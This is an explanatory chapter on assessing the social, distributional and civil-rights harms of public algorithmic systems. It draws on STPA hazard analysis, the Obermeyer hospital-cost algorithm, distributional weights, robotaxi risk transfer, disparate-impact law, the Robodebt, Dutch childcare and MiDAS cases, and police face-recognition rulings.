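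STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions for the three parts, and the older method produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes, for a total of 47 each. Both also identified a social harm that the researchers had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove non-English text may also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups, and the model may then be unable to draw what artists from those groups describe. In the data-preparation part, only STPA revealed hazards between teams. For instance, the ethics staff might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. One person did both analyses from the same notes, so the difference is suggestive at most, and Rismani and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

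Their study also shows clearly how an analysis's boundary can exclude a harm. The paper's background section mentions artists' complaints that companies train models on their work and that the models threaten their livelihoods, but the analysis includes neither complaint. The data-preparation part begins after someone has collected the images, and the six losses are creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The researchers discussed harms with the artists, all of whom already used the tools, but derived the losses from what artists and developers said they valued. The paper's list of values doesn't include artists' income or control over their own work.

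In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) turned this experience into guidelines for using STPA on AI. They drew on three cases: a Dutch system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian project to automate insulin doses, and image generators for storyboards. Under the guidelines, analysts consider three kinds of loss: safety-critical losses such as death, performance-related losses such as wasted time, and social losses such as reduced privacy or autonomy. The guidelines also recommend drawing boundaries around processes, such as data collection or clinical use, because developers have more control over these than over what a model learns.

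Two of the changes matter especially for public AI systems. First, a component can switch roles. The sepsis alarm is advice while doctors can ignore it. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm becomes a controller and the doctor's judgement becomes part of what it controls. The same happens to an opioid score when a state or an employer penalises doctors who override it. Second, analysts should write loss scenarios for systems that change after the assessment, such as when the developer retrains the model or people find new uses for it.

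Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams of control and feedback are poor at showing cooperation or social influence, and that the analyst's own values affect which losses appear. They suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. They also say that the guidelines can't force anyone to be thorough, and only make omissions easier to see. Their sepsis case shows how easily an omission can occur. It lists four losses: death or injury, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation and loss of patient privacy. If the alarm worked less well for some groups of babies, the harm would appear as deaths or injuries, and nothing on the list would prompt anyone to check which groups those babies belonged to.

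## Distributional effects: who bears the errors and who gets the benefits

A sepsis alarm may fail some groups of babies more than others, and an analyst would notice this only by counting the losses for each group as well as in total. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, calls it "distributional analysis" to work out how a proposal's benefits, costs and risks fall on different types of people, households or businesses. The same analysis works for a public AI system.

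### What counts as a distributional effect

Distributional effects concern how benefits, errors and burdens are divided, so totals and averages can't show them. Comparing error rates between groups can reveal some of these effects but miss others. Disparate performance, a heading in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, can cause a distributional effect, for instance when a system performs worse for groups with fewer examples in its training data. A system with identical error rates across groups can also have a distributional effect if it makes more decisions about one group or if its mistakes do that group more harm.

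A system's effect on inequality is only the change it makes. If poorer tenants already lost their homes more often before an agency bought its model, the model did not cause that gap. But a system can take an existing inequality as input and produce a new one, as a widely used hospital algorithm did.

### Harm to a group

The engineers' definition of risk, as frequency combined with severity, supplies most of the arithmetic. For a group of people it helps to split the frequency in two, because a person has to come before the system at all before it can make a mistake about them:

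**expected harm per person = exposure × error rate × severity**

Exposure is how often the system makes a decision about a member of the group, the error rate is the share of those decisions that are wrong, and severity is the average harm a wrong decision does to the person.

In an invented example, a benefits agency serves two groups of 10,000 households, all entitled to their payments. The model gives high scores to more households in group B, so the agency checks group B four times as often as group A. When a payment stops, households in group A have savings and lose about £100 in charges. Households in group B have no savings, so they fall behind on the rent and lose about £600.

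| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Households checked in a year | 1,000 (10%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Checks that wrongly stop a payment | 5% | 5% |
| Households wrongly stopped | 50 | 200 |
| Cost to each of them | £100 | £600 |
| Total harm | £5,000 | £120,000 |
| Expected harm per household in the group | £0.50 | £12 |

A household in group B can expect 24 times as much harm as one in the other group, but a test that compared error rates would not detect this difference. The average expected harm over all 20,000 households is £6.25, which is not close to the figure for either group.

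The formula also helps an analyst decide who should fix the problem. If the supplier halves the error rate, both groups gain but the ratio stays at 24. If the agency's manager cuts checks on group B to 10%, the ratio falls to six. If the agency instead pays an emergency advance within days, so that a wrong stop costs a household in group B only £100, the ratio falls to four. In STPA, these are different control actions, and two of the three do not involve the software.

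The formula uses average severity, so a figure of £600 could mean that every household loses about that much, or that most lose little and a few lose their homes. It treats errors as separate events, though several systems may reject the same person. It also does not specify which groups to compare. Discrimination law has its own test for unequal selection rates and identifies some of these groups, but not, for example, people without savings.

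Benefits need a similar count, since a system can harm people by passing them over for help.

### The hospital algorithm that predicted spending

The standard example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so many organisations use software to pick the patients. The industry estimated that such software scored about 200 million people a year.

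The researchers obtained one such algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was built to predict, and the patients' later medical records. Outsiders rarely get such data. The records came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

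The algorithm did not use race as an input, but at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The disparity arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients' care went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients' care $34,059. But a Black patient's care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than that of a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs relative to white patients'. All the patients had insurance,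 so Obermeyer and colleagues look to other explanations for the spending gap, including the difficulty of getting time off work or transport to a clinic, lower trust in doctors, and doctors' own prejudices.

A quick check of the data would probably have missed this shortfall. Black patients in the sample cost more on average, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were considerably sicker. The shortfall appears only when the analyst compares people with the same illnesses.

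To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs the top 3% accounted for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
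| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the model trained on illness was worse at finding expensive patients. Whether this is a loss depends on the programme's purpose. The manufacturer's choice to predict cost was defensible given that the programmes are partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

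The larger increase reported in the same paper, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers took the original algorithm's top 3% and replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients from below the cutoff, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which is information no model could have had in advance. So 46.5% shows the size of the gap, while 26.7% is closer to what a different prediction target could have achieved.

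Doctors corrected very little of the score's bias against Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Selecting the patients with the most predicted illnesses would have made it 29.2%. A safety assessment that listed "a doctor reviews the score" as a safeguard would have relied on a check that hardly worked.

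The manufacturer, which had no part in the study, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients after the researchers contacted it. By one measure, Black patients in that national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost target with an index that combined cost and health cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The company could do this quickly because it already had the data it needed to find the problem, but nobody had made the comparison before.

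In a hazard analysis of this case, the hazard is that equally ill patients have unequal chances of extra care. The unsafe control action is the developers' choice of spending as the target. The safety constraint is that patients with the same score must be about equally ill, whatever group they belong to. Obermeyer and colleagues write this constraint as an equation in which the expected outcome, given the score, is the same for Black and white patients. The outcome in that equation has to be health, because the algorithm very nearly satisfies the equation when the outcome is cost.

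The study does not measure the severity of the harm. It shows who missed out on places in the programme, but not how much sicker they became as a result, and it relies on the hospitals' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. It also does not compare the algorithm with what hospitals did before, so it doesn't show whether Black patients would have been better off without any software.

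In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) group the case with the Challenger shuttle and the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s, as a failure to perceive risk. They write that the developers were explicitly worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of target concealed it. The 2019 paper supports this only in part, because it records that the algorithm excluded race but not what the developers discussed. If they did regard excluding race as the safeguard against bias, it didn't address their choice of target.

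### Counting a poorer person's loss for more

Once an assessor has a figure for each group, somebody will want to add them up. Adding in pounds treats a pound as equally valuable whoever loses it, which is hard to believe: £600 is an annoyance to one household and an eviction to another. Economists call the underlying idea the diminishing marginal utility of income, and public cost-benefit analysis has a standard way of allowing for it. Analysts multiply each group's gains and losses by a distributional weight, which is higher for poorer groups. HM Treasury gives this formula:

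**weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3**

To weight a group's gains and losses, analysts divide the national median income by the group's median income and raise the result to the power of 1.3. They first adjust both incomes for household size and make-up. The exponent is an estimate of how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.46, and a group with twice the national median gets about 0.41.

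In the benefits example, suppose group A has the national median income and group B has half of it. Group A's harm stays at £5,000, while group B's rises from £120,000 to about £295,000. Now suppose that an emergency payment fund would prevent all of group B's harm, and would cost taxpayers on median incomes £260,000 a year. Whether the fund is worth having depends on the exponent:

| Exponent | Source of the number | Weight for group B | Weighted harm the fund prevents | Worth £260,000? |
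|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No weights | 1.00 | £120,000 | No |
| 1.0 | UK Treasury, for discounting | 2.00 | £240,000 | No |
| 1.3 | UK Treasury, for distribution | 2.46 | £295,000 | Yes |
| 1.4 | US guidance of 2023 | 2.64 | £317,000 | Yes |

The second row is a little awkward for the Treasury, because its guidance on discounting uses 1.0 for the same quantity. Discounting needs an estimate of it to compare people today with people in the future, who will probably be richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 before settling on the lowest.

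Assessors also risk counting hardship twice. The £600 in the example covers only the money the household lost. If the assessor had already raised that figure to reflect the misery of an eviction, multiplying it by 2.46 would exaggerate the harm.

American agencies had a similar formula for a little over a year. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, to allow agencies to apply weights with an exponent of 1.4. On 31 January 2025 the new president signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which told the budget director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the September 2003 version (White House, 2025). Britain has kept its weights, and in May 2026 its transport ministry published *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), a study of how to apply them.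 The study considers how weighting is complicated when benefits pass from one market to another. For instance, a faster bus to a poor district might raise rents there, and an analyst who gave the whole gain a tenant's weight would credit tenants with money that went to landlords.

The main objection to weights is that they hide a political judgement in a technical formula. Hammitt (2026) points out that no objective method exists for comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. Each way of estimating the value of extra income rests on strong assumptions, so somebody has to choose the weights by judgement. A minister who reads that the fund is worth £295,000 may not realise that an official's choice of 1.3 rather than 1.0 decided the result. In *Advice on guidance*, a review of the draft American circular, Blomquist would keep the main estimate in ordinary market values and show the effects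 on each group alongside, so that decision-makers can do the weighing themselves.

Supporters of weights reply that an unweighted total also rests on a judgement. It counts everyone's pound equally, which they consider a strange way to measure welfare. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, describe one type of weight as a correction for bias in the usual measure, people's willingness to pay. A rich person will pay more than a poor person to avoid the same inconvenience because an extra pound is worth less to the rich person. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth argues in *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) that such weights count everyone's welfare equally and do not favour the poor.

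Neither the weighted nor the unweighted total is neutral, so the practical answer is to report both, as HM Treasury already requires. For a safety assessment, the breakdown by group matters more than either total because the agency can use it to decide where to put a safeguard. Weights based on income would also have been a poor tool for the hospital algorithm, where the researchers compared patients by race and all of them had insurance.

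Income weights are least useful when the loss is a death. American agencies put the same value on preventing any death, whether the person is rich or poor, and under the 2023 circular, they were not to apply income weights to that value. The weighted total therefore doesn't show whether a system changes who dies, so analysts need another measure for that.

### Driverless cars that move risk to pedestrians

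Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, ask how to judge a driverless car that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. The case is hypothetical, and they offer no evidence that driverless cars are having this effect. It is useful because the car would clearly pass the usual test of safety, yet many people would reject that result.

That test is "positive risk balance", meaning fewer or less serious crashes than with human drivers. In 2024, Waymo and Cruise, the two best-known robotaxi companies, used it as their main criterion when telling the public their cars were safe. To illustrate the hypothetical with invented numbers, say human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot, while driverless cars would kill 50, with 10 in cars and 40 on foot. The risk balance would be strongly positive, but a pedestrian would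 be twice as likely to be killed as before.

Giving more weight to pedestrian deaths would make the driverless cars come out worse only if each one counted for more than 3.5 deaths inside a car. Few people who dislike the outcome believe that. They more likely object to pedestrians being put at greater risk for somebody else's benefit without being asked.

How much this matters depends on who the pedestrians are. If everyone in the region did the same amount of walking and the same amount of riding, each person's chance of dying on the road would fall by half, and there would be little to object to. The objection has force to the extent that pedestrians and riders are different people, for instance because children, old people and those who can't afford the ride walk more. An assessor would need to know who walks and who rides before calling the change unfair.

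Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of safety constraints, rather than as a low enough total risk. These constraints are limits that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system. One would normally cap total risk, and another could require that no group of road users face more danger than before. Koopman and Widen also widen "risk" to include patterns of losses, so several minor incidents can together count as serious if the same people bear them all.

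The 50-death design fails under constraints, so the engineers have to look for another. Perhaps slower driving near pavements would lead to 35 deaths in cars and 20 on foot. Pedestrians would then be no worse off than they are now, but five more people would die each year than under the first design. A person could reasonably accept this, and would prefer it on totals alone if they counted a pedestrian's death as more than 1.25 deaths in a car. But if no such design exists, a strict constraint keeps human drivers on the road, and 50 more people die each year than under the first design. Koopman and Widen do not say what should happen then. Their definitions let stakeholders set the limits, but give no rule for when the limits conflict or when the existing system also breaks them. Koopman and Widen do acknowledge that human drivers make every type of mistake they list.

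Regulators already apply some constraints of this kind. American safety officials had one company recall a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Koopman and Widen expect that people would still consider the system unreasonably risky even if a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions and made roads safer overall, because the system would break traffic law by design.

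Their real examples, most of them from 2023, include a less dramatic transfer of risk. A robotaxi may stop where it is when it can't handle a situation, which lowers the risk of a crash for its passengers. If it stops in front of a fire engine, it shifts risk to whoever is waiting for the fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. None definitely led to an injury, and a count of crashes would leave out nearly all of them. An STPA could include them without a new definition of safety if the analyst drew the system boundary wide enough to include the emergency services.

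Eleven of the 74 incidents were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district in the centre of the city. Koopman and Widen find this concerning, and they may be right, but the count alone can't show that the district bears more than its share. The Tenderloin also has some of the most emergency calls in the country, so a robotaxi there has more chances to block a fire engine. To tell whether call volume explains the count, the city would need to know how many miles robotaxis drive in each district and how many emergency calls each district has. Even if the rate per call were ordinary, residents would still face more blocked fire engines than people elsewhere, and the companies could reduce that by testing somewhere else.

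## Civil-rights impacts: discrimination, due process and surveillance

Federal civil-rights law does not protect people from discrimination for being poor, so Tenderloin residents could not sue under it merely because fire engines were blocked more often in their district than in richer ones. Police officers who stopped the same residents because of their race would break the law even if every stop ended within a minute. An assessor looking for civil-rights impacts therefore has to ask what the law entitles people to, as well as how much they lost.

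Injury and violation can come apart in either direction:

| | Measurable injury | No measurable injury |
|---|---|---|
| **Right violated** | An agency takes money that a claimant never owed, without a hearing | Police scan a passer-by's face without a proper legal basis and delete the image at once |
| **No right violated** | After a fair hearing, an agency correctly ends a payment that a household had come to rely on | An agency correctly approves a claim |

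Civil-rights impacts also differ from distributional effects. An agency that denied every claimant a hearing would violate everyone's rights even though it treated all groups alike. A model can do 24 times as much harm to households without savings, as in the earlier benefits example, without breaking discrimination law, unless those households also tend to share a protected characteristic such as race or disability.

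### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice "falls more harshly on a protected group", according to the National Law Review, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent. A model that lowered people's scores because of their ethnicity would be disparate treatment. The hospital algorithm that predicted spending did not use race, so a complaint about it would most naturally allege disparate impact.

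The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact as a form of discrimination in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. A power company had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for jobs that needed neither, and the requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants. In 1991, Congress wrote the principle into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

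For the first step, federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a shortcut under which they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Suppose a retailer's screening software passes 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 35 of 100 from group B. The rates are 50% and 35%, and 35 ÷ 50 is 0.70, so the software fails the rule. Five more passes in group B would raise the ratio to 0.80, which is enough to meet it. Failing the rule does not settle a case, because the retailer can still show that what the software tests for matters in the job.

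The rule works badly with few applicants. In an example from Thomas (2009), an employer promotes all three candidates from one group and two of the three from another. The ratio of the promotion rates is 67%, which clearly fails the rule. But if the employer had picked the one unsuccessful candidate at random, there would have been a one in two chance of picking someone from the second group.

Small numbers can also hide a real disparity. The table shows how often the rule would flag group B if chance alone decided which applicants turned up on the day:

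| Applicants in each group | Software passes 50% of both groups in the long run | Software passes 50% of group A and 35% of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 58% |
| 100 | about 6% | about 78% |
| 1,000 | almost never | over 99% |

With ten applicants in each group, the four-fifths rule flags fair software in more than a quarter of hiring rounds and misses unfair software in 42% of them. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* examines both types of error for a range of pass rates and finds both substantial. The regulation partly accounts for these errors. A large gap may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, and a smaller gap may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". According to Tobia, in *Disparate Statistics*, federal appeal courts are split on whether a small impact, such as one percent, matters in law.

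The exception for small numbers protects a fair employer from a false alarm, but it leaves a group of ten applicants unprotected from unfair software. Software is easier to test than a human interviewer because an assessor can rerun it on several years of past applications to get a large enough sample to judge.

The result also depends on which outcome the assessor counts. In the earlier benefits example, the agency wrongly stopped payments to 0.5% of group A and 2% of group B, so group B was four times as likely to suffer the error. If the assessor instead counts the households that avoided the error, the rates are 99.5% and 98%, and their ratio of 0.98 easily passes the rule. The rule suits decisions where a good share of people succeed, but it can conceal rare, serious harms.

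### Federal policy after 2025

The American government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports that in April 2025 the president ordered all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of it. By the end of September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had stopped pursuing such cases, according to Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact*. The EEOC reasoned that intentional discrimination is inherently more egregious. Its only Democratic appointee objected, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, citing the growing use of AI hiring tools that can contain unintended biases.

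In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers federally funded programmes. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

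The fullest legal argument for the change is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June. It holds that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make race-based decisions to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against those who passed. The opinion interprets Title VII as using disparate impact only to expose practices that are likely to reflect intentional discrimination. Under this reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and an alternative counts only if it would serve that purpose equally well.

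By analogy, this reading would probably excuse the hospital algorithm, because predicting cost served a real business purpose and the version that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients. Yet sicker Black patients missed out on care, and this did not require anyone to intend discrimination. The opinion's objection to race-based decisions has more force against discarding results people have already earned than against choosing a better target beforehand. In *Ricci* itself, the Supreme Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. The opinion is stricter, and treats even a neutral change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An American assessor would therefore do well to record the non-racial reason for a change, such as that the programme exists to treat illness.

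None of this repeals Title VII. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis by an employer-side law firm, stresses that the 1991 statute and the Supreme Court's precedents still stand, that workers can still sue, and that states including California and New Jersey have adopted or proposed their own rules on AI in hiring. The EEOC has moved to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, and sent its proposal for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, from the small trade site TrustList, reports that the commissioners approved the withdrawal by two votes to one on 8 December 2026. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), published the same day, covers a different vote, which ended the requirement that large companies report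 their workers' race and sex each year.

People who use public services have lost more legal protection against unintentional discrimination than job applicants have. Title VI covers patients, students and people served by government agencies, but since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, private individuals have been unable to sue under it over unintended impact. They relied on agencies to enforce rules against such impact, so where an agency has dropped its rule, they have no claim of this kind under Title VI. An assessor can still measure the disparity, but fewer laws now require anyone to act on it.

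### Three wrongful accusations

Due process is the right to fair treatment before the state takes something away. In a benefits case, this normally means that the person learns what they are accused of, sees the evidence, and can respond to someone with the power to change the decision. Three governments denied due process to large numbers of people while using very different kinds of software.

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff reviewed the high-scoring applications without seeing what had raised the score. If they found a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they could demand a whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. Staff also investigated whole childcare agencies on suspicion of fraud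 and treated parents as suspects for using them, so the model selected only some of the people who were harmed.

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by simple averaging, without machine learning. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income for the other half. Averaging would assign them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden A$13,000. The department then expected the person to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

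Michigan's unemployment agency automated even more of the decision. Between 2013 and 2015, its system, MiDAS, flagged discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records, sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, and issued a fraud finding if the claimant did not reply within about ten days. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when they found work. The state then demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

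| | Netherlands | Australia | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What was automated** | Choosing which applications staff would check | Calculating the debt and demanding it | Detecting the discrepancy, finding fraud and setting the penalty |
| **People affected** | At first an estimated 26,000 parents; the state has since recognised over 40,000 victims | About 433,000 | About 40,000 accused |
| **Main missing safeguard** | Reasons for the suspicion, and a penalty in proportion to the mistake | Proof of the debt before demanding it | Notice that reached the person, and a hearing before the state took money |
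| **Official findings** | A parliamentary inquiry (2020) found breaches of fundamental principles of the rule of law; the data regulator found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory | The Federal Court declared one such debt invalid (2019); a royal commission (2023) found the scheme neither fair nor legal | The state's supreme court let victims claim damages for breach of due process (2022), and the state settled for $20 million |

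Michigan later reviewed the fraud findings and found that 85% of the 40,195 made by computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. Staff involvement was associated with a much lower error rate, though the two sets of cases may have differed in difficulty. But 44% is still too high for such involvement to count as a safeguard, so requiring that a person review each case is not enough. A stronger requirement would bar the agency from taking money until the claimant has seen the evidence and had a real chance to answer it.

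That requirement would have stopped most of the harm in Michigan and Australia, where the accusations proved unfounded once someone checked the facts. It would have helped Dutch parents less, because many had made the small mistake that officials accused them of, and until 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the practice of reclaiming the full benefit. A fair hearing can't prevent harm when the rule itself is harsh, so an assessor also has to examine the penalty.

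Australia's Robodebt scheme had a working appeal route, but successful appeals did not correct the scheme. From 2017 onwards, tribunal members ruled against debts calculated by averaging. The department accepted the loss in each case, did not take the question to a higher court, and kept sending demands to everyone else. In terms of STPA's control structure, the feedback existed but never reached anyone who would change the calculation. An assessor who checked only whether claimants could appeal would have passed Robodebt, so the assessment also needed to ask what happens to the rule when a claimant wins.

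### Face recognition that makes no mistakes

In all three benefits cases, officials made false accusations, so a sufficiently thorough test for errors could have revealed the problem. Suppose instead that a police force films a lawful protest, its software correctly identifies everyone, whatever their ethnic group, and the police arrest no one. The software would pass tests for accuracy and disparate performance.

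The police now hold a list of people who attended. A civil servant, or an immigrant waiting for a visa decision, may stay at home next time. This affects privacy and freedom of assembly, and more accurate software increases the harm because people could more easily deny attending if the list were unreliable. In a hazard analysis, the unsafe control action here is supplying a correct match. This harm fits under lost privacy and a surveillance state in Jatho and colleagues' list of losses for police face recognition.

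The loss is hard to measure because nobody can count the people who stay away from protests because of surveillance. The problem also predates software. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain for keeping records of an elderly man's attendance at peaceful protests, which officers had compiled without face recognition. Software reduces the work of identifying protesters, which would take a police force months to do by hand for a crowd of ten thousand.

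The same court decided a closely parallel case, *Glukhin v. Russia*, in 2023. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, identified him and, as the court accepted, used live face recognition to locate him in the metro a few days later. Although police had identified the right man, the court found violations of his rights to privacy and free expression, and warned that such use could deter people from exercising their rights.

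Britain's leading case concerned a man whom the software did not identify at all. South Wales Police scanned crowds in Cardiff and compared the faces with watchlists of several hundred people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was probably scanned twice, once among Christmas shoppers in 2017 and once at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. He was on no watchlist, and the system deleted the data of people who did not match almost immediately. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal nevertheless ruled for him on three grounds:

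- The rules left too much to individual officers' discretion, both over whom to put on a watchlist and over where to use the cameras, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law".
- The force's data protection assessment was inadequate because it wrongly assumed that this requirement had been met.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that it was biased. The breach lay in failing to check.

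The judges rejected the argument that the scanning was disproportionate. They considered its effect on Bridges negligible and declined to multiply that effect by the number of other people who had walked past, although the trials may have scanned around 500,000 faces. The three successful grounds all concerned choices made before the cameras were turned on, which makes *Bridges* unusually useful to a safety assessor. For example, an engineer could put into a specification the requirement that written rules define who may go on a watchlist and where officers may search for them.

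British police have since moved from trials to routine use of face recognition. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and counted ten false alerts. Eight of those ten people were Black, but the force considered the numbers too small to be statistically significant. Small numbers cause the same problem when applying the four-fifths rule. At the start of 2026, Britain still had no statute specifically for police face recognition. Forces relied on their general powers, on human rights, equality and data protection law, and on official guidance. The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025 and announced in January 2026 that the number of vans carrying live face recognition would rise from 10 to 50.

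The European Union is stricter about live scanning. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live scanning in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding an abducted child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which would be the easiest way for police to identify people in a crowd afterwards.

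### Whether a safety analysis can hold a right

A conventional risk assessment weighs losses against benefits, but many lawyers and philosophers hold that rights cannot be traded this way. On their view, a court may not convict an innocent person to calm a riot, however large the benefit. If they are right, an analyst who lists "loss of privacy" beside "wasted police time" misdescribes the loss of privacy by implying that privacy is worth some amount of police time.

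In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguishes between treating rights as a goal, which means trying to keep the total number of violations low, and treating them as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. Suppose that identifying everyone at one protest would help police catch a gang that frightens people away from five others. The goal of minimising violations would favour identifying the protesters, but a side constraint would forbid it.

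One reply is that safety engineering has fixed limits too. An analyst using STPA can write "police must not identify people because they attended a lawful protest" as a constraint, and engineers must then meet it even if doing so is inconvenient. This works well for rules about conduct that an agency can follow every time, such as giving notice before taking money, but not for outcomes that nobody can guarantee. "The agency must never accuse an innocent person of fraud" would rule out every fraud check, including one by careful human caseworkers. If the analyst relaxes the constraint to allow a tolerable rate of false accusations, the trade-off returns. Koopman and Widen's constraints on road deaths have the same problem. Fixed limits can also conflict, as when scanning a station would invade the privacy of thousands of travellers but might save a kidnapped child's life.

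In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, a proposal for the Council of Europe, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) try to combine the two approaches. Project teams grade the likelihood and extent of each risk to a right, with the people affected taking part, and plan how to reduce it. The brief they worked from also called for pre-emptive measures where a high risk to rights cannot be mitigated. This limits trade-offs, but somebody still has to decide which risks are high and whether mitigation has failed.

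A second reply is that the law permits most rights to be limited, but only if the limit passes certain tests. English courts ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure serves it, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the effect on people's rights. Identifying a whole crowd to prevent violence would probably fail the third test, because police could instead compare faces with a short list of people wanted for violent offences and delete the images that don't match. These tests differ from cost-benefit analysis because a measure that fails any of the first three is unlawful even if its total benefits exceed its total costs.

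If a measure passes the first three tests, the fourth is a weighing exercise for which courts have no agreed scale. *Bridges* shows how much the result depends on the method. An engineer would multiply a small effect on each person by 500,000 people, but the judges refused to. Multiplying is also risky, because enough trivial annoyances would eventually outweigh a life. But considering each person separately misses the effect on protest as an institution when everyone who attends expects to be identified.

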